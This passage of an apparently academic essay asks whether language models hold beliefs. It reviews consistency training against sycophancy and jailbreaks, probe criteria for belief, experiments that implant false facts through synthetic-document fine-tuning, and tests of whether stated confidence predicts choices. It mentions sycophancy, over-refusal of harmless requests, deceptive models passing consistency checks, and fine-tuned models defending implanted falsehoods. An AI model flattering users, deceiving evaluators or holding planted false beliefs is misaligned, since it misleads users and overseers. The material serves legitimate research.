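where y is the answer to the neutral prompt and the sum runs over all the altered prompts x. Nobody has to write a correct answer, because the model supplies its own target.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) compared this method with one that makes the model's internal activations match instead of its answers. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. But training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

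Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can make existing faults worse. It amplified sycophancy in model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it.

The two results are compatible, because consistency training spreads whatever behaviour it starts from. If the answer to the neutral prompt is sound, copying it to the other prompts removes the influence of the user's opinion. If the model already flatters the user in response to the supposedly neutral prompt, the training copies the flattery. Something similar can happen without a neutral prompt, when training simply rewards agreement between two sampled answers. If a model flatters the user with probability r, two independent answers agree on whether to flatter with probability

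r² + (1 − r)².

This is 0.58 for both r = 0.7 and r = 0.3. The model can raise it by flattering more in the first case and less in the second, so the same reward strengthens a common fault and weakens a rare one. This is only one possible explanation for the amplification, but it suggests examining the target answers before training a model to repeat them.

Even where the training works, some sycophancy remains. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested five models on a measure where 50% would mean no sycophancy. They averaged 90% before training, 78% after training on answers and 80% after training on activations. The two methods differed much more on biasing cues held out for testing. Training on answers reduced the influence of those cues by 22% relative to the untrained models, while training on activations reduced it by 96%. How well consistency generalizes to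 new cues may therefore depend on whether the training targets answers or activations.

### How far the gains spread

Calanzone and colleagues tested most directly whether making a model consistent in one logical relation also makes it consistent in others. They trained Llama 2 7B with their logical loss on rules about negation, implication, or both, and then tested every version on all the relations. Under negation, a model should accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Reverse implication means that if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird. The first column of scores gives accuracy on facts, and the rest give the consistency of the model's own answers.

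| Rules in training | Facts | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implication made the model almost perfect on facts and implications, but it then gave the same verdict on a claim and its negation for 99% of the claims. Testing only implications would have made this model look consistent. Training on negation improved results on reverse implication but worsened them on implication. Training on both gave the best average, well above that of the much larger Llama 2 70B without such training, but it gave lower accuracy on facts than training on implication alone.

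The combined training also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 52.3 to 62.2, an increase that Calanzone and colleagues do not consider harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts raised perplexity to 116.9.

Gains spread more reliably to new facts under the same kind of rule. Models trained on implications about animals and everyday objects also did better, without further training, on EntailmentBank, where conclusions about science follow from several linked steps. Training on negation alone did not improve performance on EntailmentBank. In another experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and cars, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications from 0.63 to 0.80, but consistency on reverse implications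 fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

So far, researchers have therefore mostly produced local consistency over relations that they specified in advance. This consistency often extends to new facts and sometimes to new wordings, but not dependably to new relations. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of consistency might generalise more broadly, as models trained to follow a limited range of instructions learned to follow instructions in general. To test this, researchers could train a model on relations such as negation, implication and rewording, and then check for a kind of consistency left out of the training, such as credences that obey the laws of probability.

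## Whether consistency is enough for belief

Suppose one of these training methods worked so well that a model never contradicted itself. Its statements would pass any test a solver could run. The more often systems without beliefs would also pass, the less this result would support the claim that the model has beliefs. Several familiar things pass easily, for different reasons, and each requires a different addition to the test.

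### Five consistent cases

A novel's sentences can all be consistent with one another without the novelist believing them. When she writes that her heroine caught the night train to Vienna, she is imagining it, not asserting it. The novel is therefore a counterexample to the premise that a system's statements express what it would believe, and so is a consistent story written by a chatbot. We can exclude the novel by requiring that the system treat a false statement as a mistake. If somebody proved that no night train ran to Vienna that year, a person who believed the sentence would withdraw it, but a novelist could leave it in.

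An encyclopaedia is harder to exclude, because its articles are assertions and their writers mostly believed them. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. None of the proxy's premises is false here, since if an encyclopaedia believed anything, it would presumably be what is on its pages. But the conclusion does not follow, because editors can make a book consistent without giving it beliefs. The argument also needs the condition that the system itself uses the information. An encyclopaedia may give the Eiffel Tower's address on one page and describe the French railways on another, but only a reader can use the two together to plan a trip.

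A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms, does combine statements. If its axioms are that all swans are reptiles and that all reptiles lay square eggs, it will conclude that swans lay square eggs. It derives the consequences of its axioms more reliably than any person does, but it will work just as well if somebody replaces the axioms with their opposites. Its output means only that the theorem holds if the axioms do, so reading "Swans lay square eggs" as its opinion again breaks the premise about what statements express. The extra condition is that the system's statements must depend on how the world is. Accuracy on familiar questions is a practical but imperfect test of this, since somebody could happen to choose true axioms.

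A spy with a well-rehearsed cover story has beliefs, but her statements do not express them. If we used consistency as a proxy, we would correctly conclude that she has beliefs but be wrong about what they are. A solver cannot expose her, because it compares her statements only with each other. We also need her statements to fit what she does. If she says she has never visited the embassy but walks straight to its back door, her action is better evidence of what she believes than her story is. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller, so good performance alone would not tell us whether a model is deceptive or truthful.

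The last case is a model that asserts only tautologies, such as "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't", which express no belief about the weather. Tautologies are consistent with each other and with any other consistent statements. The model would therefore pass whether or not it had beliefs, so passing is no evidence that it has them. We can exclude this case by requiring the model to make claims that rule out possibilities. Ten independent yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. Answering all ten leaves one combination, while a thousand tautologies leave all 1,024. A consistency score should come with a measure of how many possibilities the statements rule out. The overly cautious models that Pres and colleagues warn about are a milder version of this case.

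### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

The conditions these cases call for resemble the four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Herrmann and Levinstein use the criteria to describe what a representation inside a model must be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. A researcher reads such a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract information from the model's activations.

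Accuracy means that what the probe reads is mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. This is required because beliefs should help to explain why language models perform so well. If supposed beliefs were usually false and their errors never harmed performance, something else would have to explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a developer could mislead a sensible model by filling its training text with falsehoods. They chose accuracy because truth is much easier to check than reasonableness. But accuracy can only be checked on settled questions, which excludes topics like free will and Keynesian economics, where we might most like to know what a model thinks.

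Herrmann and Levinstein require the representation to be rich as well as coherent in the sense used so far. If it gives a value to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author", it should also give one to the two sentences joined by "and". They require all this partly because standard theories of rational belief do, and partly because a good measurement should not change when the same thing is put in slightly different words. Coherence also lets us interpret the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model accepted "Seven is larger than two" but rejected "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we would not know what it thought about the two numbers. Unlike accuracy, we can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's credences in the two possibilities must add up to 1.

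Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. A researcher could then train a probe on statements about cities and numbers and use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them.

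Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output, because beliefs guide action. To test for it, a researcher alters the representation and checks whether the model does worse. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. The researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. It is hard to know what output to expect, because that depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

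When applied to statements, these criteria exclude most of the five cases. The novel and the theorem prover fail on accuracy, and the encyclopaedia fails on use. The tautologies fail on richness, since the model takes no position on the simple claims that they combine. The spy fails on accuracy if she lies about matters we can check, but otherwise only the use criterion can exclude her. Uniformity excludes none of them by itself, which is unsurprising because it exists mainly for the researcher's convenience.

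Meeting all four criteria may not be enough for belief in the full sense. A navigation app could meet them within its narrow subject, since it has a mostly accurate and coherent map, stores every town in the same way and uses the map to choose routes. Chalmers would say it has quasi-beliefs, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would deny that it has beliefs.

### Rivals to truth

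A researcher who looks only for coherence may find a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world w", where w is a possible world other than our own, "believed by most Westerners", and "true and easily verifiable". They say properties like these made a method that searched models' activations by consistency alone fragile. The table below compares what is true with what would be true if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, using 1 for true and 0 for false.

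| Statement | Actual world | World with the tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | 1 | 0 |
| The tower is not in Paris | 0 | 1 |
| The tower is in Paris or Rome | 1 | 1 |
| The tower is in both Paris and Rome | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are logically consistent, and so would be a column for any other possible world. If a test contains n independent claims, there are 2ⁿ such columns. Twenty claims give 1,048,576 consistent sets of answers, and only one of them is entirely true.

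A model's statements could follow one of these rivals. For example, a model might say that bats are blind because most people think so. Its statement may then reflect a belief about what people think and no belief about bats. The argument is therefore less about whether a model has beliefs than about which beliefs we can attribute to it from its statements.

A rich enough set of statements seems able to separate truth from some of the rival properties that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, but not from all of them. They expect that many structures would still be approximately coherent, however varied the sentences. One rival that could be ruled out is the property of being both true and easily verifiable. If a claim is true but hard to verify, neither the claim nor its negation has this property, although exactly one of the two is true. Including obscure claims and their negations would therefore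 distinguish this property from truth, even if the researcher did not know which claims were true.

Majority belief fails in the same way on claims about which most people have no opinion. It can also fail on linked claims, as the vote of the three medical sources did. But a similar measure, the average credence of a group whose members are each coherent, passes however many statements the researcher adds.

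The other possible worlds are also consistent. Adding sentences with "and", "or" and "not" does not exclude any of them, because the values of the simple claims already determine the values of the compound ones. Each new independent claim doubles the number of possible worlds. Background axioms exclude some, such as those in which a tower stands in two cities, but leave very many. Settled facts exclude more. If we know the answers to 15 of the 20 claims, only 2⁵ = 32 worlds remain, but they disagree about the other five claims, which are the ones we wanted to ask about.

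The large number of rivals makes the problem look worse than it is, however. Training does not reward a model for describing an arbitrary possible world, unless a prompt asks for fiction. It does reward learning what people commonly think or what raters like to hear, because this helps the model predict text or earn high ratings. Researchers can test for these few rivals with questions on which they differ from the truth, such as questions about popular misconceptions. In doing so, they check accuracy as well as coherence, and so accept that coherence alone is not enough.

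### Related facts

A wider set of questions can also reveal how firmly a model holds an answer. *Illusions of Confidence?*, a study mostly by researchers at Zhejiang University, compares this approach with sampling agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The researchers collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they then inserted an invented discussion in which several other AI agents confidently gave the same plausible but wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

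The fall in accuracy shows that perfect agreement across samples does not guarantee a stable answer, but changing an answer does not always show a lack of belief. Someone who remembers an obscure name differently from everyone else in the room may reasonably doubt her memory. The size of the fall depends on the test. In a later experiment on Qwen3 with a different set of questions, accuracy under unanimous wrong answers was still 62% for the less firmly held facts and 81% for the more firmly held ones.

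To distinguish these two groups, the researchers asked about neighbouring facts. Some questions checked an attribute of the correct answer, some checked a consequence, and some asked the model to pick the answer out from similar things. They collected 2,000 facts with an average of about eight neighbours each, and a neighbour had to win the approval of at least two of three human experts. The resulting score, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

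score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same for its m neighbours. Taking the mth root keeps the score from falling just because a fact has many neighbours. Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Its score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 0.52, although the ordinary average for the neighbours is 0.70. One weak neighbour therefore lowers the score considerably.

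In one example, a model consistently answered that a railway began in Belfast, "which is located in Waldo County, Maine". When asked directly whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a text that placed Burnham Junction, at the other end of the line, in Waldo County, it changed its first answer from Belfast to Burnham Junction. A solver could have found the contradiction about Belfast only because someone had asked the model whether Belfast is in Waldo County.

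Despite its name, the score combines two of the four criteria, coherence and accuracy. It counts correct answers, so a model with a consistent but false picture of Maine would get a low score. Including accuracy makes the score a better measure of belief than a solver's verdict, but it also means that the study cannot show how much coherence contributes by itself.

The researchers then took facts with perfect sampling agreement and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They tested both groups with misleading peers and with misleading texts from sources such as friends, blogs or academic papers. Some of these texts were entirely true but about the wrong subject. For example, a question about Newton might follow a consistent and accurate account of Leibniz. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each kind of pressure.

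| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Texts, low score | Texts, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

In every comparison, accuracy was about 8 to 12 points higher for the facts with high scores. The gap showed no clear trend with size among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, these facts were also easier and better known, with a median popularity of about 7 on a ten-point scale, against about 4 for the others. Frequent repetition in the training text could explain both the correct neighbours and the resistance to pressure, so a high score may indicate a firm belief without being what makes it firm.

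Some models also changed their answers under peer pressure without losing the information. When the researchers asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider its answers in that setting, its accuracy on the low-scoring facts rose from 70.8% to 83.5%.

The researchers also tried to make new facts more stable with a method called structure-aware training. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and first trained it on reworded questions and answers. They then kept a frozen copy of this model, which answered each question with no text before it. A second copy learned to match the frozen copy's probabilities when related facts or unrelated web text came before the question. Under pressure, the second copy answered 60.6% of questions correctly on average, compared with 30.9% after training on rewordings alone and 33.4% after training on supporting evidence.

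*Illusions of Confidence?* reports that the new method cut brittleness by roughly 30%, which corresponds to the gain of 27 to 30 percentage points in accuracy under pressure. If brittleness is instead measured by how much accuracy falls under pressure, it shrank by nearly half, from 61.5 points after training on rewordings to 32.4 with the new method. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the new method started from a model that had already been trained with one of the others.

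The researchers acknowledge that the method could also protect a false answer from correction, because the second copy learns to give whatever answer the frozen one gives. And because the method directly trains the model to resist context, that resistance is weaker evidence of a firmly held belief than resistance that arose without such training.

### Consistency as a training target

Training for consistency weakens the evidence in the same way. In the earlier example, 90% of systems with beliefs and 30% of those without them would pass the test, so a pass triples the odds that a system has beliefs. If developers then train every system on the test until 99% of those with beliefs and 95% of those without them pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.04.

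People also learn to be consistent. Parents and philosophy lecturers point out contradictions to children and students, and we do not conclude that the people they correct lack beliefs. This shows that a trained state can still be a belief, but not that trained consistency is good evidence of one. We do not rely on a child's consistency to tell whether she has beliefs, because she looks for her toys where she left them long before anyone teaches her logic. But for a chatbot that only answers questions, consistency might be a large part of the evidence.

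On Hofweber and colleagues' argument about function, training for truthfulness may turn a model's states into beliefs if it is what gives those states the function of being true. The same training could also make a consistency test less informative about those beliefs, just as rehearsing for an exam can teach pupils some history while making their marks a less useful measure of what they know.

But this argument supports training for truth, not for consistency as such. A model can get a reward for agreement by repeating the same mistake, so that reward would at most give its states the function of agreeing with each other. The case is stronger that methods that also train on known facts produce beliefs, but mostly because of the facts rather than the consistency.

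### Three systems with the same statements

Suppose three systems give word-for-word identical answers to a thousand questions, with no contradictions. The filtered system is a model with a solver that deletes any statement that conflicts with an earlier one. The drilled system is a model trained on a list of relations, such as negation and implication, and it is consistent only on those. The general system had the same training, but its answers are also consistent on relations that were not on the list, such as reversed questions and the laws of probability.

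If the thousand questions test only the listed relations, a solver gives the same result for all three systems. New questions about other relations would separate the drilled system from the general one. They might not expose the filtered system, because its solver, given suitable axioms, can catch contradictions that training did not cover. A researcher could expose the filtered system by giving it a task that requires action. If the model sometimes treats the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, the solver can delete the sentence "The tower is in Rome", but a filter on statements does not stop the model from booking a flight to Rome for someone who wants to see the tower.

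Whether the filtered system has beliefs depends partly on the account of belief. On a dispositional account, the model and the solver together might count as a believer, provided that the solver checked actions as well as words. On the representational account, the model still has conflicting states, and the solver makes the text consistent. People also stop themselves from contradicting what they have just said, but a person who notices a contradiction can change her mind as well, whereas deleting a sentence doesn't change the model.

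The general system provides the best evidence of belief, because its answers agree even where training did not reward agreement. They may agree because they depend on a single representation of the world. The model may instead have learned a general habit of checking its text for contradictions, without having a settled view on the questions. That habit would do little to make answers agree across separate conversations, so researchers should look for agreement there.

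So far the general system is mostly hypothetical. Pres and colleagues hope for broad generalisation but do not claim to have shown it, and Calanzone and colleagues' model became much worse at negation when they trained it only on implication. On present evidence, a model trained for consistency is more likely to resemble the drilled system, and researchers should assume that it does until tests on other relations show otherwise.

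### Implanted facts

Some researchers have trained models to believe particular falsehoods. These researchers know where the supposed belief came from and can check how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were technical and less plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

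For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then tried three ways of implanting the fact in the model. The first was to put a persuasive text in the prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, changed selected weights to replace one association with another. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all fitted the description. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept bringing up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

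Their tests of generality checked whether the model used an implanted fact when nobody mentioned it. If a model believes that cakes normally bake at 450°F and not 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, its advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out unclear answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both produced models that used the facts widely, though less so for the absurd ones, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. In one case, an implanted law of gravity affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

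The two successful methods, prompting and fine-tuning, differed in robustness. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the fine-tuned ones generally kept it and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Absurd facts were less robust, even in fine-tuned models. For example, a model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

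These results help explain why generality alone is not enough for belief. A prompted model can work out the consequences of a premise much as a theorem prover does, then drop the premise when asked what is really true. The fine-tuned models behaved more like believers, although their developers had engineered both the fact and its agreement with related claims. Their behavior is the best experimental support for the view that training can produce something like a real belief. However, Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and say it is uncertain how well the method will work on much more capable models.

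Robustness can also be a fault. On Schwitzgebel's account, a belief should be stable only until contrary evidence turns up, and the opponent in the debate about cakes was right. A model that nobody could persuade would score perfectly on robustness while failing to respond to reasons. The fine-tuned model's resistance was somewhat justified, since thousands of documents had supported the higher temperature and only one critic opposed it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, Slocum and colleagues also found that varying the amount of reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on the model's adherence to six implanted facts.

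Finally, they trained probes on the models' internal representations to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. After both prompting and fine-tuning, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most absurd facts. The probe results thus suggested that the prompted models believed the false fact, even though many of them abandoned it when questioned.

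Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed only some of the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning, namely all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

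A probe that can pick out an implanted fact has not necessarily detected disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and that the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The probe may have detected the style of the documents from which the model learned the fact. The model could still believe the fact, just as a person can believe something she remembers reading in a sensational newspaper.

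## How well inferred beliefs predict what models choose

Researchers have to infer the beliefs a model picked up in ordinary training from what it says and does. When they implant a false fact instead, they already know which belief to look for and which answers it should change. Smolin and Wilder use some of a model's answers to infer a latent belief, which is a single number for each case, and then test how well that number predicts the other answers. Unlike a solver, which can only compare statements, their method also uses decisions, such as whether to test a patient or accept a bet.

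### Sixteen answers about one case

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of the three fields they also used to compare instances (kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments). In every case, the model has to answer a yes-or-no question from incomplete evidence. The evidence is a real patient's profile from an American health survey, the transcript of a game with hidden roles, or the materials of an experiment with two conditions, A and B.

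The model answers 16 prompts about each case. Each prompt contains the whole case and asks for reasoning before the answer.

- Three prompts ask how likely the fact is: as a number between 0 and 1, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges.
- One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve ask for a decision under stated terms. Four of these give a probability above which the model should act, four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

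The twelve decisions form four matched sets of three. Suppose that the model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.4.

- If the prompt tells it to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 33.3%, it should screen, because 0.4 is above the threshold.
- If the prompt offers a bet that gains 2 points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 when not, it should accept, because the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.
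- If missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one, it should screen, because screening has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and not screening has one of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

A model with a credence of 0.3 should decline all three. In general, the threshold is 1/(r + 1) both for a bet that gains r points or loses 1 and for a decision in which one error is penalized r times as heavily as the other. Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The two kinds of decision are equivalent only for an agent that maximizes expected points, regardless of risk.

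The tests covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, at temperature 1. The analysis included only cases in which a program could read all 16 answers. This requirement removed very few cases for most models, but it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

### From answers to a latent belief

The latent belief, z, is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the model's degree of belief in the fact. For a decision a, where a = 1 means to act, the formula is

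logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) = log[x / (1 − x)]. The numbers α and β describe how a particular model makes a particular decision. It is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its threshold, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the threshold is one third and z is 0.4. The model then acts 57% of the time if β is 1, 76% if β is 4 and over 99% if β is 20.

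Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive. They code each decision so that acting is the appropriate choice if the fact is true, so a positive β means that a model becomes more willing to screen a patient as its belief in the disease grows. With a negative β, the model would prefer to screen patients it thought were healthy. This could still be explained as a strange wish to test healthy people, because, as Wilder remarks in a blog post, any behaviour can be rationalised by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to an agent.

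Without such restrictions, a good fit would prove nothing. The 13 decisions about a case can be written as a string of ones and zeros, such as 1011001110100, and read as a number between 0 and 1 in binary. A sufficiently flexible formula could recover every decision from that number even if the model had chosen at random, so there would be no point in calling the number a belief. Under the restriction, each decision can switch from "no" to "yes" only once as z rises. If the thresholds are sharp, the decisions can then form at most 14 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible strings.

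The formula also assumes that the average probability the model states for a case equals z, which sets the scale of z. It further assumes that the 16 answers are independent of each other for a given z, so z has to account for everything that links them. If a model were unusually cautious about certain patients in all its bets but not in its probability estimates, the formula would fit poorly.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters from about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the result on the remaining 20%. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They never used the answers they were predicting to infer z.

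### How good the predictions are

Concordance measures how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model's answers to a prompt differed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For highly capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with capability. Adding a second latent number, or replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible rising curve, left the predictions almost unchanged, so one number seems to capture most of what the answers have in common.

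A stricter test used a single formula for every decision with stated terms:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 33.3% for the bet that gains 2 or loses 1. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, so the formula they used to predict bets, for example, had not been fitted to any. They also estimated the formula in two fields and tested it in the third, and ran a test that held out both a framing and a field. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

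For a strong model, the stated probability alone predicts choices nearly as well as the full set of other answers. Smolin and Wilder compared the two sets of predictions, counting only the part of concordance above 0.5. If the full set gave 0.92 and the stated probability gave 0.88, for example, the stated probability would recover 0.38 / 0.42, or about 90%. In the best models, it recovered more than 90%. In weak models, it was a much poorer guide to the latent belief, which was itself only loosely related to what the models did.

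### Incompatible numbers and predictable choices

A model can give answers that don't fit together and still be predictable. Suppose a model answers as follows about four patients.

| Patient | Stated probability of disease | Screen if at least 33.3% likely? | Accept a bet that gains 2 or loses 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | No | No |
| B | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

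If the model's only goal is to maximize expected points, its answers for patients B and C conflict, because it should accept the bet whenever its credence is above one third. But the model seems to bet only when its credence is above about 0.7, so an observer could predict that it will refuse a bet at a credence of 0.5. The main formula allows for this higher threshold because each decision has its own α and β. A coherence test would report two conflicts, while the latent-belief method finds one belief and an unexpected threshold.

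Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. They note that risk aversion could explain this difference, so it may not be a mistake. The strongest model largely lacked such framing effects, and its thresholds were closest to those in the prompts. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. This seems a little too strong for the weakest models, whose choices rose only slightly and erratically with the latent belief.

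The stricter test takes the threshold from the prompt, so a model that used its own threshold of 0.7 for bets would become harder to predict when the formula came from the other framings. This is a reason to give the transfer results more weight than the main ones.

### Whether stated confidence matches action

Other researchers start from the confidence a model states and ask whether its actions fit. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked whether a roughly rational agent could hold the stated probability as its real belief and still act as the model does. They derived two conditions without assuming they knew what the agent wanted.

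The stated probability must be sufficient, meaning that it includes all the information about the fact that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of disease to each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 10 of those 20 are ill, but only 20 of the other 80, the model's diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. The probability must also guide action, so as it rises, the model must shift towards choices that are better if the patient is ill.

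Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how badly it failed, they predicted which patients were ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly moved in the wrong direction in one.

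Sufficiency can fail even when a model isn't withholding information. If the stated probability is a noisy reading of a belief, a decision made in a separate conversation is a second reading, and two readings nearly always contain more information than one. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment showed that different lines of reasoning shift stated probabilities considerably. When they replaced the stated probability with the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, decisions by highly capable models added little information about the true answer.

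Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent with each other. A model's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of the credences it would have after learning a further detail, such as the patient's age group, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. This is a problem for the consistency proxy, because it means that coherence among a model's statements is a poor guide to whether the model acts on them.

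Passing both tests of action would show only that the data are consistent with an agent that has the belief. It would not prove that the model has it, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could produce the same data.

### Bets, searches and penalties

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the models the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model should bet on an event if its own stated probability is higher than the market's, and against it if lower. No model bet this way more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could do the task in principle. When the event was a fair coin landing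 heads, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount.

The direction of each model's bets did, however, correlate at around 90% between prompts that told it to maximise its money and prompts that told it to maximise the logarithm of its money. A stable belief may have guided the bets, with stated confidence being a poor measure of it, or the models may have had a habit of betting on one side. The example prompt in Pal and colleagues' paper illustrates the task with a bet on "Yes", which might have encouraged such a habit. In either case, a latent belief inferred from one set of bets would predict the other set, so distinguishing the two explanations requires testing whether beliefs inferred from one kind of answer predict answers of another kind.

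Pal and colleagues found weaker mismatches in other tests. Models with access to a reliable search tool used it only somewhat more when their confidence was low. When a user challenged an answer, models tended to defend it more often if they were confident of it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the rate of defending answers always rises with confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy barely predicted how well its confidence matched its actions, with an average correlation of 0.17. Pal and colleagues think poor measures of confidence and unstable models probably both contribute to the mismatches.

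These models are older than most of those in Smolin and Wilder's study, and given the trend with capability, we would expect them to do worse. But a third experiment found a mismatch in somewhat newer ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. With credence c in its answer, a model should answer only if

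c − (1 − c) × λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

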